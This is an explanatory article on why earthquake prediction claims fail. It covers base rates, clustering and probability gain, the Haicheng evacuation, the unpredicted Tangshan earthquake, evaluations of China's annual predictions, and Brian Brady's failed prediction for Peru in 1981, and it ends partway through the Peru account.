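# Earthquake prediction claims: why notable ones failed, and what a useful forecast of earthquake timing must state

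## What an earthquake prediction is, and how often earthquakes happen anyway

An earthquake prediction states in advance when and where an earthquake will strike and how large it will be. For a century, people have based such claims on radon gas, animal behaviour, electrical signals, the spacing of past earthquakes and patterns among small ones. No method has yet given reliable short-term warnings of large earthquakes. The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors earthquakes, says in *Can you predict earthquakes?* that neither it nor any other scientists "have ever predicted a major earthquake".

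People still claim successes, and some of these claims concern real earthquakes that struck more or less as someone had said they would. Judging such a claim requires knowing its exact wording from before the event and how often an earthquake fitting that wording happens anyway. That frequency is easy to underestimate. For example, a claim that an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more will strike somewhere in the world in the next two days comes true slightly more often than not.

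### How faults load and slip

The plates of Earth's outer shell move past one another by a few centimetres a year. At a fault, a fracture where two blocks of rock meet, friction usually holds the sides together while the rock farther away keeps moving. The rock near the fault bends and stores energy. When the stress exceeds what friction can hold, the fault starts to slip at one point, and the slip spreads along it. The rock on both sides springs back, and part of the stored energy travels outward as the waves that people feel.

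Seismologists call this account elastic rebound. It implies that a fault that has just ruptured needs time to build up stress again. For example, the *Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*, from a research consortium called the Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC), gives the northern San Andreas fault a lower chance of a large earthquake than the southern part, partly because the northern part ruptured as recently as 1906.

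The rate at which plates load a fault can be used to estimate the average time between its large earthquakes, but the actual intervals vary widely. If a fault slips 3 metres in each large earthquake and the plates load it at 30 millimetres a year, the average interval is about a hundred years. Scientists use this calculation where the historical record is too short to count past events. Nobody can directly measure the stress on a fault ten kilometres down or the strength of the rock there, and an earthquake on one fault changes the load on its neighbours. An earthquake's size depends on how far the rupture spreads after slip begins: hardly anyone notices one that stops after a hundred metres, while one that continues for several hundred kilometres is a catastrophe.

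Magnitude (M) measures the size of the earthquake itself. The shaking in a particular town also depends on its distance from the fault and the ground beneath it. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of one means ten times the ground motion and about 32 times the energy, according to USGS's *Earthquake Facts and Statistics*. A prediction of an M6 "give or take one" therefore covers everything from an M5 to an M7, which releases about a thousand times as much energy as an M5.

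### Prediction, forecast and early warning

News reports use these words loosely. A prediction is a statement that an earthquake will occur within a stated time window, area and magnitude range. USGS requires it to define three elements:

1. the date and time;
2. the location;
3. the magnitude.

Many public predictions omit one of the three elements. Others include all three but state them so broadly that the prediction cannot fail. The agency's examples are an M4 earthquake somewhere in the United States within 30 days and an M2 on the West Coast today. According to the agency, an earthquake loosely resembling the prediction often follows, and the predictor claims success even though one or more of the elements was badly wrong.

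A forecast gives the probability that an earthquake will occur within a stated time window, area and magnitude range, whereas a prediction says whether one will. USGS mostly uses "forecast" for the days and weeks after a large earthquake and "probabilities" for long-term figures, as it explains in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, but the two differ only in the length of the window. After a significant earthquake, USGS publishes the expected number of aftershocks of M3 or more and the probability of damaging ones of M5 or more for the next day, week, month and year. In July 2019, after earthquakes of M6.4 and M7.1 near Ridgecrest in the California desert, it put the chance of another M6 or larger within a week at 8%, according to Live Science's *SoCal Has An 8% Chance of Another Huge Quake This Week*. If no such earthquake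 had followed, the forecast would not have been wrong, because the only way to check an 8% forecast is to collect many like it and see whether earthquakes followed in about 8% of cases.

Early warning begins only after a fault has started to rupture. Seismometers near the source detect the first, weaker waves, computers estimate the earthquake's location and size, and alerts travel to phones and machines faster than the damaging waves. People get seconds to tens of seconds, enough to take cover or stop a train. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning Overview* includes a notice that ShakeAlert, the American system, is not earthquake prediction. A working alert system is therefore not evidence that anyone can predict an earthquake days ahead.

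### How often earthquakes happen

The base rate is how often earthquakes of the stated size occur in the stated area and length of time, whatever anyone predicts. Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, and they do so in a regular way. Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter described the pattern in 1944:

log10 N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in some area and period. The constant a reflects how active the area is, and b sets how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. With b equal to 1, earthquakes become exactly ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. IRIS's *How Often Do Earthquakes Occur?* (2025), a fact sheet from an American seismology consortium, gives a factor of roughly ten as a rule of thumb.

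The official counts are consistent with this. USGS's *Lists, Maps, and Statistics* gives worldwide counts for each year from 2000 to 2021. Over those 22 years, there were on average about 1,766 earthquakes a year of M5 or more, 152 of M6 or more, 15 of M7 or more and 1.2 of M8 or more. The ratios between successive counts are 11.6, 10.2 and 12.2, which correspond to values of b between 1.01 and 1.09. An earlier edition of USGS's *Earthquake Facts and Statistics* puts the number of earthquakes between M2 and M2.9 at 1.3 million a year, or one about every 24 seconds.

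To turn a yearly rate into the chance of a hit, the usual starting point is the Poisson model, in which earthquakes occur at a constant average rate and independently of one another. Call the rate λ and the length of the window t. Cut the window into a large number n of short slices, each with a chance λt/n of containing an earthquake. The chance that every slice stays empty is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times, which approaches exp(−λt) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one earthquake is whatever remains:

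P = 1 − exp(−λt)

In the last ten years of the table, 2012 to 2021, there were an average of 138 earthquakes of M6 or more a year worldwide, or about 140. For a two-day period, λt is then 140 × 2/365, or 0.767, and P, the chance of at least one, is 54%. (The higher 22-year average would make it 57%.) For M7 or more, at 15 a year, λt is 0.082 and P is about 8%.

An 8% chance of success by luck is a respectable test for one prediction, but people who predict earthquakes seldom stop at one. Ten separate two-day predictions of an M7 somewhere in the world have a 56% chance of producing at least one hit, and people will remember the hit. Loosening the terms after the event also makes a hit more likely. For a single prediction, counting an M6 as close enough to the predicted M7 raises the chance from 8% to 54%. Adding a day at each end of the two-day window raises it from 8% to 15%.

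### What naming a region does to the odds

The chance falls steeply when a claim is limited to one region. USGS counts for the United States average 6.2 earthquakes of M6 or more a year from 2000 to 2012, the last year with a complete count. *UCERF3*, the official long-term forecast for California, estimates that an earthquake the size of the destructive M6.7 Northridge earthquake of 1994 occurs somewhere in the state about once every 6.3 years on average. The California Geological Survey produced the forecast with USGS, SCEC and others. The Poisson formula converts these rates into the following chances of at least one qualifying earthquake.

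| Claim | Average per year | Any 2 days | Any 7 days | Any 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M6 or more, anywhere in the world | 140 | 54% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| M7 or more, anywhere in the world | 15 | 8% | 25% | 71% |
| M6 or more, United States | 6.2 | 3% | 11% | 40% |
| M6.7 or more, California | 0.16 | 0.09% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 600 in the two-day column, though a headline could describe either claim as "major earthquake predicted this week". A hit on the bottom row would be worth a serious look, but a hit on the top row would be almost no evidence that the person who made the prediction has any skill.

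Even a prediction for a narrow region is likely to come true if its time window is long enough. At the same California rate, the chance of at least one earthquake of M6.7 or more somewhere in the state over 30 years is above 99%. The statement "California will have a big earthquake" is therefore almost certain to come true. It is useful to people who write building codes, but it is too vague about timing to help anyone decide where to sleep tonight.

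### Why the Poisson model is not enough

Earthquakes are not independent of one another, although the Poisson model treats them as if they were. The yearly counts show this. In a Poisson process with an average of 152 earthquakes of M6 or more a year, the standard deviation would be about 12. The actual totals range from 111 in 2017 to 205 in 2011, the year of the M9.1 Tohoku earthquake in Japan and its many large aftershocks. The 2011 total is more than four standard deviations above the mean.

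Earthquakes cluster, meaning that one earthquake raises the chance of others nearby for days or weeks. Most of the later ones are smaller, and seismologists call them aftershocks. Occasionally a later one is larger, and seismologists then call the earlier earthquake a foreshock. Two days before the M9.1 Tohoku earthquake, an M7.3 struck the same area, and according to USGS, it counted as the mainshock until the M9.1 happened. Nobody can identify an earthquake as a foreshock until the larger one has happened.

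The most quoted figure for how often a larger earthquake follows a smaller one in California comes from Jones (1985), *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California*. Lucile Jones, a USGS seismologist, took every earthquake of M3 or more in the southern California catalogue from 1932 to July 1983. She removed the aftershocks, since the question was what an apparently independent earthquake might lead to. Of the 4,811 earthquakes left, 287 were followed by a larger one within 5 days and 10 kilometres. That is 6%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

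Most of the 6% are small earthquakes followed by slightly larger ones, as expected from the Gutenberg–Richter relation. The chance that an earthquake of M3 or more would be followed by a mainshock of M5 or more was under 1%. If the first earthquake was M5 or more, the chance rose to 6.5%, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. The chance of a larger earthquake also falls quickly, roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the first one. About a quarter of the larger earthquakes came within the first hour and 70% within the first day.

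Other estimates are roughly similar. Southern California Earthquake Data Center's *Earthquake Information* lists a 1.5% chance that an earthquake will be followed by a larger one at the same place within an hour, and a 6% chance within three days. USGS's *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock* puts the worldwide chance of a larger earthquake nearby within a week at about 5%. Officials have used such numbers for decades. In October 1985, USGS told California's emergency office that an M4.7 earthquake under the Coronado Bay Bridge in San Diego had about a 5% chance of being a foreshock. Jones (2015) recalls in *A 30-year history of earthquake crisis communication in California* that this was the agency's first such statement to the office.

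The same data look much more promising when counted backward from mainshocks. In *Foreshocks (1966-1980) in the San Andreas system, California*, Jones found that 7 of 20 mainshocks of M5 or more, or 35%, had foreshocks within a day and 5 kilometres. A person deciding what to do after a small earthquake needs the 6% figure, because the 35% applies only once a mainshock has happened. Many claims about precursors (changes in the ground, air, water or animals said to signal a coming earthquake) are based on how many earthquakes had the signal beforehand, and leave out how often the signal appeared and no earthquake followed.

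Clustering changes the base rate in two ways. It leaves more days without earthquakes, so the true chance of at least one M6 in a randomly chosen two days is somewhat below the Poisson figure of 54%. Right after a large earthquake, and near it, the chance is far above the Poisson figure. Anyone who issues predictions just after earthquakes will therefore beat a Poisson null hypothesis (the model of chance against which a prediction record is tested) without knowing anything new. The dispute over the VAN electrical signals in Greece was partly about this problem. A stricter null hypothesis includes clustering, and the standard way to do this is the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model, in which every earthquake temporarily raises the rate of others nearby.

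The Poisson model also ignores the slow rebuilding of stress on a fault after it ruptures, but for short-term claims this matters much less than clustering, which can multiply a short-term probability by hundreds or thousands. In the version of UCERF3 that accounts for the time since each fault last ruptured, the 30-year probability of an M6.7 earthquake on a given fault section ranges from about a fifth of the Poisson value to about twice that value.

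### Hits, false alarms and probability gain

An alarm is the period, area and magnitude range in which a method predicts an earthquake. It is a hit if a qualifying earthquake occurs within it and a false alarm if none does. A qualifying earthquake outside every alarm is a miss. None of these counts is enough on its own to judge a method, which could avoid all misses by declaring a permanent alarm for the whole planet, or all false alarms by never declaring one. An evaluation must therefore also measure how much time and territory the alarms covered.

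Jones's catalogue shows that an alarm rule can look statistically impressive and still seem worthless. Suppose someone had declared an alarm after each of those 4,811 earthquakes, predicting a larger one within 5 days and 10 kilometres. They would have scored 287 hits, compared with about six at most by chance if earthquakes occurred independently and evenly across the region. But the rule would also have produced more than 4,500 false alarms. If the San Andreas figures are any guide, it would have missed most earthquakes of M5 or more, because most had no foreshocks.

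Probability gain puts a number on how much a forecast adds. It is the forecast probability divided by the base-rate probability for the same window, area and magnitude:

gain = forecast probability / base-rate probability

The Ridgecrest forecast gave an 8% chance of an earthquake of M6 or larger within a week. The UCERF3 rate for M6.7, converted with b equal to 1, implies about 0.8 earthquakes of M6 or larger a year in California, or a 1.5% chance in any week. The forecast's gain over the statewide rate is therefore a little over 5. Its gain over the rate for the desert around Ridgecrest would be much higher, because the base rate is lower in that smaller area, so a gain is hard to interpret unless the area is also stated.

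For a small area the gain can be very large. By Jones's figures, southern California had about two independent earthquakes of M5 or more a year, over some 320,000 square kilometres. If these were spread evenly, the chance of one within 10 kilometres of a given point in a given 5 days would be about 1 in 36,000. Just after an M5 at that point the chance is 6.5%, a gain of more than 2,000. The true gain near a busy fault is smaller, since earthquakes are already more common there. Even so, a city that evacuated after every M5 would evacuate about fifteen times for each mainshock that followed.

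## China, 1975 and 1976: the Haicheng evacuation and the unpredicted Tangshan earthquake

In the early 1970s, many seismologists expected earthquake prediction to become routine within about ten years. Don Anderson, head of the seismology laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, told a reporter in 1971 that with enough money it would be possible to forecast an earthquake in a given area to within a week, according to Nautilus' *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors* (2016). In 1976, the US National Research Council concluded that prediction might be possible within ten years in areas with enough instruments, according to Johnson's *Earthquake prediction* (2012).

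This optimism came mainly from a physical theory of why precursors should exist and an evacuation in China that seemed to show that people could act on them.

### The dilatancy theory

Christopher Scholz, Lynn Sykes and Yash Aggarwal of Columbia University put forward the dilatancy-diffusion theory in 1973. It was meant to explain many different reported precursors by a single process:

1. As stress on the rock around a fault nears the breaking point, small cracks open and the rock swells. This swelling is called dilatancy.
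2. The cracks open faster than groundwater can fill them. Compressional (P) waves slow down, because a partly empty crack is easier to squeeze than a full one. Shear (S) waves, which move the rock sideways, slow down much less, so the ratio of P speed to S speed falls.
3. Water pressure in the rock drops. This lets the sides of the fault press together more tightly, which strengthens it for a while and delays the earthquake.
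4. Water seeps in from the surrounding rock, and the P waves speed up again.
5. The water pressure recovers, the fault weakens and the earthquake begins.

A seismologist would therefore look for a fall in the speed ratio followed by a recovery. The recovery would indicate when the earthquake would happen. A longer fall would indicate a larger earthquake, because a larger earthquake should involve more cracked rock, which takes longer to refill. The same process could tilt the ground, change water levels in wells, alter the rock's electrical resistance and release radon from fresh cracks.

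Soviet seismologists had already reported such changes in wave speed, and two informal successes in the United States followed. In the summer of 1973, Aggarwal was recording a swarm of small earthquakes at Blue Mountain Lake in New York. He told colleagues to expect one of about M2.5 to M3 within days, and an M2.6 struck. James Whitcomb of Caltech then received credit for predicting an earthquake of about M4 near Riverside, California, in January 1974.

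Both successful predictions were weak evidence. An M2.6 earthquake is not surprising during a swarm. Jones's catalogue implies about twenty independent earthquakes of M4 or more a year in southern California, so the value of the Riverside prediction depends on how narrowly it defined the area and the dates. A harder test came in 1976, when Whitcomb publicly predicted an earthquake of M5.5 to M6.5 near Los Angeles within a year, but it did not occur.

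Better measurements also undermined the theory. In the early studies, seismologists timed waves from small earthquakes, whose locations and starting times they had to estimate from the same recordings. An error in the location can look like a change in wave speed. Quarry blasts avoid this problem because their locations and times are known, and researchers who timed repeated blasts through the same rock found no changes in wave speed.

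Scholz (1997), in *What Ever Happened to Earthquake Prediction?*, argued that his colleagues had given up too easily. By his account, researchers carried out the Californian tests half-heartedly, covered only earthquakes of around M5, and got inconclusive negative results. Dilatancy might therefore still occur before some larger earthquakes. But the theory was useful for prediction only if wave speed fell regularly before earthquakes, and it did not.

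David Schaff of Columbia University later searched better data, using the ground's constant background vibration to track seismic wave speeds day by day around the M6.0 earthquake at Parkfield, California, in 2004. Nautilus reports that he had 13 seismometers within 20 kilometres of the epicentre and also found no significant change in the days before the earthquake.

### Haicheng: the warnings and the evacuation

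China had started a far larger prediction programme after earthquakes in Xingtai, south-west of Beijing, killed about 8,000 people in 1966 (toll from *Tangshan earthquake, 1976*). At its peak it involved 35,000 amateur groups in schools, factories and public buildings, according to *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (Sornette, Mearns and Wheatley, 2020). The groups watched wells, animals and simple instruments, while professionals ran the more elaborate equipment. The Cultural Revolution was under way, and the authorities persecuted many scientists but wanted results from seismologists. "Chairman Mao told us to predict earthquakes, so we had to," Chinese colleagues told Robin Adams, a visiting seismologist from New Zealand.

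On 4 February 1975, an M7.3 earthquake struck near Haicheng, in the north-eastern province of Liaoning. Months later, the government announced that it had predicted the earthquake and saved thousands of lives. Foreign scientists could not check the details for decades. In 2006, Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada and colleagues published a reconstruction based on formerly classified documents and interviews with people who had taken part. Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction* retells much of it.

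The first warnings covered months or years. In 1974, scientists meeting in Beijing expected an earthquake of M5 to M6 around the northern Bohai Sea, next to Liaoning, within two years. The State Council, China's cabinet, responded with Document No. 69, which called for keeping 109 professional monitoring centres working and set up a regional group under the Liaoning earthquake office. Early in 1975, the scientists revised the prediction to M5.5 to M6 in the first half of that year. They were right about the region and the period, but the Haicheng earthquake was M7.3, which releases about 90 times as much energy as an M6.

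A short-term warning had already failed by then. After an M5.2 earthquake in the region on 22 December 1974, the provincial earthquake office predicted another of about M5 by 5 January. None came, but 600 workers stayed away from an oil field because of the warning.

Small earthquakes began near Haicheng on 1 February, and 33 had occurred by the 3rd. *The foreshock sequence of the February 4, 1975, Haicheng earthquake (M=7.3)* places the early ones within a volume about two kilometres across. The largest so far, an M5.1, struck on the morning of the 4th.

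Some local officials ordered evacuations that morning and other residents left their homes without any order, but no single authority evacuated the whole region. In Yingkou County, next to Haicheng, the head of the earthquake office, a former army officer named Cao Xianqing, had been preparing since late January. He had organised rescue and transport teams, thousands of items of winter clothing and about 25 tonnes of baked food. In one village in the county, a film operator showed films outdoors to draw people out of their houses.

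Accounts disagree about when the evacuation was ordered. Nautilus and a USGS page, *Historic Earthquakes*, give 3 February. Science Friday dates the local orders to the morning of the 4th, and Johnson describes an evacuation well under way by 2 p.m. that day. The later date fits better with the M5.1 earthquake as the trigger. The M7.3 earthquake struck at 7:36 p.m. on the 4th.

### How many lives the evacuation saved

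Early reports overstated the evacuation's success. *Earthquake Prediction*, an article from the Geophysical Institute in Alaska, stated that nobody had died. The accepted toll is now 2,041. *The situation of earthquake in Liaoning Province in 1975* (2018), from the disaster-data service IKCEST, attributes 1,328 of these deaths directly to the earthquake, 372 to the cold and 341 to fires. The deaths from cold show that leaving a house in a Liaoning winter carried its own risk, though many survivors would have had no house to return to.

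USGS cites an estimate that deaths and injuries would have exceeded 150,000 without the prediction and evacuation. The recorded total was about 30,000, but the evacuation does not account for the whole difference. Many of the region's wood-framed houses withstood the shaking fairly well. The most dangerous buildings were newer schools, offices and shops of unreinforced brick and concrete, and most of these were empty by early evening. The evacuation saved lives where officials organised it, but the difference between the two totals does not show how many.

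### Whether Haicheng was a prediction

The 2006 study found predictions by individual scientists but no official short-term prediction, according to Kelly (2023) in *This Day in History*. No authority had officially stated that an earthquake of a given size would strike a given area within the next day or so. The official statements that specified a time, place and size gave time windows of months or years and magnitudes that were too small.

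Even so, Wang and colleagues called the Haicheng prediction legitimate, according to Highly Allochthonous' *A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* (2006). Officials had expected a damaging earthquake, and some moved people out of danger hours beforehand. The researchers also described the prediction as "a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive judgement, and good luck". China's Institute of Earthquake Forecasting still calls it the first successful imminent prediction of a large earthquake.

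The evidence officials relied on matters because only a repeatable signal could help people elsewhere. A US team that visited China in 1976 concluded that the prediction was based mainly on the foreshocks. Months of reports about wells, animals and tilting ground had also put officials on alert, so accounts that credit the foreshocks alone slightly overstate their role. Without those reports, an M5.1 foreshock might not have led officials to move so many people out of their houses.

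However, there is little reason to think these other signs contained real information about the earthquake. Some of the anomalies turned out to come from nearby irrigation. The Chinese geologist Li Ping told Beijing Review (2013) that the ground-deformation readings behind the prediction had been within the margin of error. According to Nautilus, Cao later admitted basing his warning partly on the foreshocks but mostly on superstition. He had read in a book that the heavy autumn rains of 1974 would "surely be followed" by a winter earthquake.

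The foreshocks did not show how large the next earthquake would be. In Jones's Californian data, about 6.5% of earthquakes of M5 or more were followed by a larger one nearby within five days. If the Gutenberg-Richter b-value is 1, only about one in 160 earthquakes larger than M5.1 reaches M7.3. The chance of an M7.3 after an ordinary M5.1 would then be roughly 1 in 2,400. The Haicheng swarm was far from ordinary and probably raised the odds, but by how much depends on how often similar swarms die out without a large earthquake.

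The physical connection between the foreshocks and the mainshock is still unclear. The study of the foreshock sequence suggests that the mainshock began about six kilometres south of the foreshocks, probably on a different fault. It estimates that the foreshocks added very little stress there, so they are unlikely to have triggered the mainshock directly.

### Tangshan: anomalies but no foreshocks

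Less than eighteen months later, at 3:42 a.m. on 28 July 1976, an earthquake of about M7.8 destroyed the industrial city of Tangshan, 180 kilometres east of Beijing. Most people were asleep indoors. Officials had issued no warning and did not know that a fault ran beneath the city.

The official death toll at Tangshan is about 242,000. Sornette and colleagues put it between 240,000 and 650,000, and the seismologist Susan Hough writes that many people believe the true figure was two or three times the official one. Even the lowest figure is more than a hundred times the toll at Haicheng.

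The prediction programme covered Tangshan, as Document No. 69 had also set up a regional monitoring group for Beijing, Tianjin, Tangshan and Zhangjiakou. *The success of the prediction of Haicheng earthquake* (2008), a Chinese account of both events, places the failure to predict the Tangshan earthquake at the imminent stage, when officials must decide whether to act within days.

The Tangshan earthquake had no foreshocks like those near Haicheng, but observers did report many other anomalies before it. USGS nonetheless writes that none of the precursors seen near Haicheng appeared before Tangshan. In 1981 the Chinese scientist Jian-zhong Zheng published a list of 159 anomalies from the years before the earthquake, 102 of them from the final year. The list, which Sornette and colleagues worked from, includes changes in well water, radon, electrical resistance and underground stress.

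These reports did not point to Tangshan. Stress anomalies clustered more around Beijing than around Tangshan. Some of the last radon anomalies appeared more than 400 kilometres from the epicentre, and the gravity and magnetic anomalies tended to appear farther from it as the earthquake approached. Only the anomalies in natural electric currents in the ground were closely associated with the epicentre, and seismologists at the time did not know to give them special weight. No one gathered the readings from hundreds of stations into one database, so amateur staff often had to draw conclusions from a single station.

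Sornette and colleagues argue that the combined count could have given a warning. They ignored where each anomaly occurred and modelled only how quickly the reports accumulated:

rate of anomalies ∝ (tc − t)^(−α)

Here t is the present date, tc is the date at which the rate would become infinite, and α sets how sharply the rate rises. They take tc as the predicted date of the earthquake. Their estimates of α were around 0.7, so the rate rises by about 60% each time the remaining time halves. They fitted the full model, which also adds a regular oscillation, to the data available on each successive day. The predicted date became increasingly precise from about 20 days before the earthquake, although it tended to be several days too early.

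This result covers only one earthquake, and the researchers already knew its date. Zheng compiled the list afterwards, and it is incomplete. An official report shows about twice as many sites with electric-current anomalies. An unusually dry period could also have lowered the wells and raised the radon readings. The same model fitted the Haicheng anomalies badly. Most importantly, there were no comparable records from periods without a large earthquake, so Sornette and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate. In their simulations, the method raised an alarm in the last ten days about 93% of the time, but the simulations assume that anomalies follow the model.

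### Why foreshocks are not enough

A prediction rule that relies on foreshocks will miss every earthquake without them. In the Californian study described earlier, 13 of 20 mainshocks had none. More instruments help only if they detect foreshocks that people would otherwise overlook.

If officials evacuate after smaller swarms, they will catch a few more earthquakes but order many more needless evacuations, and they will still miss an earthquake like Tangshan. Waiting for a sequence as dramatic as Haicheng's will reduce false alarms but miss more earthquakes. The false alarm of December 1974 and the successful evacuation of February 1975 happened in the same province within two months, each after an earthquake of about M5.

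### Testing China's annual predictions

Two famous earthquakes cannot show whether a national prediction programme has any skill. China's official annual predictions offer a better test, because they name areas where earthquakes are expected in the coming year, so researchers can count all the hits and misses. Shi, Liu and Zhang (2001), in *An evaluation of Chinese annual earthquake predictions, 1990–1998*, made this count for earthquakes of M5 and above.

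They divided the country into 3,743 cells. For each year, a cell counted as either predicted to have an earthquake or predicted to have none. They then calculated an R-score:

R = (cells with successfully predicted earthquakes / cells with earthquakes) − (cells with false alarms / cells without earthquakes)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1. Declaring an alarm everywhere scores 0, because it catches every earthquake but also raises a false alarm in every quiet cell. Declaring no alarms also scores 0, and choosing cells at random averages 0.

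Choosing cells blindly is too easy an opponent, since anyone can do better by picking places where earthquakes are common. Shi and colleagues therefore compared the official predictions with three kinds of random prediction, which Luen and Stark (2008) describe in *Testing earthquake predictions*:

- One chose the same number of cells as the official prediction, with every cell equally likely.
- Another made a separate random draw for each cell, with a higher chance of an alarm where earthquakes had been more frequent in the past.
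- The last also favoured historically active cells but kept the total number of alarms equal to the official number.

The official predictions scored about 0.18 on average, which is better than the random ones but still modest. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 cells have earthquakes in a year, and the predictions cover 450 cells, including 6 of those 20. Then R is 6/20 − 444/3,723, or about 0.18. The predictions miss 14 of the 20 cells with earthquakes. A cell under alarm has a 1.3% chance of an earthquake, against a base rate of 0.5%, a probability gain of about 2.5.

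It is also unclear how much of this skill went beyond knowing where earthquakes had recently struck. Shi and colleagues removed presumed aftershocks from the catalogue before scoring, but Luen and Stark note that such adjustments are rough and that none of the three random methods used earthquakes from the test period. A forecaster who just marked the areas around recent earthquakes might also have beaten the random methods.

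Luen and Stark showed how easily this can happen with a simple rule. After every earthquake of M5.5 or more worldwide, the rule predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. Applied to 2,013 earthquakes from 2000 to 2004, it correctly predicted 85, even though they did not count earthquakes that followed a larger one nearby. When they shuffled the earthquake dates 1,000 times and kept the alarms fixed, the highest number of successes was 48. The rule would easily pass a standard significance test, though it only exploits the clustering of earthquakes.

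A later Chinese study, *Scientific evaluation of annual earthquake prediction efficiency based on R-value* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2004), reported a higher average score of about 0.26 over 13 years, with the best results for earthquakes of around M6. It counted only earthquakes of M5.5 or more in western China, where earthquakes are more frequent, but kept the minimum at M5 in the east, so its score is not directly comparable with the earlier one. Annual predictions with either score could help a government choose where to inspect buildings and store supplies over the coming year, but they could not have told the people of Tangshan which night to sleep outside.

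## Peru 1981, New Madrid 1990, Japan 2025 and the planetary-alignment posts: public alarms without a tested method

Researchers could score China's annual predictions because each one named areas and a year. Public alarms more often come from one or two people with an untested method. Some alarms give a date, place and magnitude, so anyone can see when they are wrong. Brian Brady made such a prediction for Peru in 1981, and Iben Browning made one for Missouri in 1990. Neither earthquake happened, but in the months before the predicted dates people cancelled trips, bought insurance and closed schools.

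Other warnings leave out so much detail that some later earthquake will nearly always seem to fit. Many of the SSGEOS warnings, which the Dutch earthquake enthusiast Frank Hoogerbeets bases on the positions of the planets, are like this.

### Peru: from rock bursts to a magnitude 9 earthquake

Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines, studied rock bursts, in which the rock around a deep mine shaft suddenly breaks, often violently. In 1974 he reported that before rock bursts in an Idaho mine, P waves had slowed by 6 to 8% and tiny fractures had become less frequent. Larger failures seemed to have longer warning periods, as Scholz and his colleagues had recently proposed for earthquakes. Brady had little data and did no rigorous statistics, but Hough (2010), in *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction*, notes that many prediction papers of the time were no better.

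Over the next few years he built a theory with roughly these steps:

1. Stress opens many small cracks in the rock.
2. A weakened "inclusion zone" forms around the cracks and marks out where the main break will happen.
3. The cracks start to collapse, which causes a rise in small fractures or small earthquakes, followed by a marked drop.
4. The whole zone fails, as a rock burst in a mine or as an earthquake in the crust.

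The theory depended on scale invariance, the idea that a process works the same way at every size. Hough points out that there is good evidence for this among earthquakes of different magnitudes. That evidence does not show that a rock burst is a miniature earthquake. Rock bursts happen where mining has removed the pressure on neighbouring rock, whereas most large earthquakes are slip on existing faults.

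Brady looked back at the small earthquakes before the 1971 San Fernando earthquake near Los Angeles and found the rise and fall he expected. He then turned to Peru, where an M8.1 earthquake had killed 78 people near Lima on 3 October 1974. Its aftershocks died down abruptly after an M7.1 on 9 November. Brady took the quiet as a sign that a far larger earthquake was coming. William Spence, a USGS geophysicist, supported him and judged that the offshore fault could produce one.

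Hough's account shows how the prediction changed:

| When Brady stated it | What he predicted |
|---|---|
| August 1977 | M8.4 near Lima in late 1980 |
| June 1978 | M9.2, give or take 0.2, in late October to November 1981 |
| April 1981 | A foreshock of M8.2 to M8.4 on 28 June 1981, then a mainshock above M9 |
| By late June 1981 | First earthquake moved to 10 July |

These were not the only versions. The Christian Science Monitor's *The perils of predicting earthquakes* gave the dates as 10 August and 15 September.

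If the 1978 version of the prediction had come true, it would have been very hard to explain as luck. Seismologists have recorded only five earthquakes of about M9 or more since 1900, so the chance of one in a given six weeks is about 0.5% worldwide and much smaller off Lima. But each change of date gives the forecaster another chance to be right by luck.

Supporters of the Peruvian prediction had already accepted a loose match in southern California. In June 1979 Brady wrote in an internal memo that an earthquake of about M7 was in preparation near the Salton Sea. That October an M6.4 struck about 50 kilometres south of the lake. Spence called this an "apparently successful forecast" that lent credibility to the Peruvian one. An M6.4 releases about an eighth of the energy of an M7, and the area is one of the most seismically active in California.

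### NEPEC's hearing and the quiet day in Lima

People in Peru began to hear of the prediction in late 1979. Early the next year, the head of the country's Red Cross asked the United States for emergency supplies, including 100,000 body bags, and the list leaked to the press.

USGS scientists found the prediction unconvincing, but for a long time none of them publicly criticized it. Rob Wesson, a senior USGS official, explained the difficulty in a 1980 letter: "Who wants to state that there will be no large earthquake in Peru" within a few years? The agency finally arranged a formal review by the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), the panel of scientists that advises it on predictions. The council met in Golden, Colorado, on 26 and 27 January 1981.

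On the first day, Brady talked about thermodynamics, magnetic forces and equations he likened to Einstein's. The chairman, Clarence Allen, stopped him, saying "no one is understanding what is going on". Some press coverage made this sound like a point in Brady's favour. The *Rocky Mountain News* quoted Paul Krumpe, a science adviser at the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, as saying, "It might as well be Einstein up there."

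The council pressed harder for equations the next day. Brady produced a simple one, in which the warning pattern lasts longer before a larger earthquake. By his own account, the pattern had lasted about eight years before the San Fernando earthquake, which was roughly M6.6. The pattern in Peru had lasted only seven, yet he was predicting an M9. Brady answered that temperature and other factors also mattered. Unless he could say how much, the equation could not produce a date that others could check.

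The council concluded that nothing in the data or the theory lent "substance to the predicted times, locations, and magnitudes". It added that nobody could rule out a major earthquake on any given day.

In March 1981, the Christian Science Monitor's *An earthquake warning has been discounted* reported that the council had settled the matter for Peru and that Brady would withdraw his prediction if no significant foreshocks had come by May. He did not withdraw it in May, and anxiety in Lima grew. His supporters at the disaster-assistance office called the hearing a "trial and execution", according to *Memories of the Future*, an Oregon State University textbook chapter on earthquake forecasting. CBS News broadcast an interview with Brady in June, close to the predicted date.

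John Filson of USGS flew to Lima on 25 June, at the US embassy's request, to reassure people. Every newspaper he saw had at least one front-page story about Brady. Hotel staff told him bookings were about a third of normal. Brady had by then moved the date to 10 July, but the news seems not to have reached Peru, where people were still waiting for 28 June.

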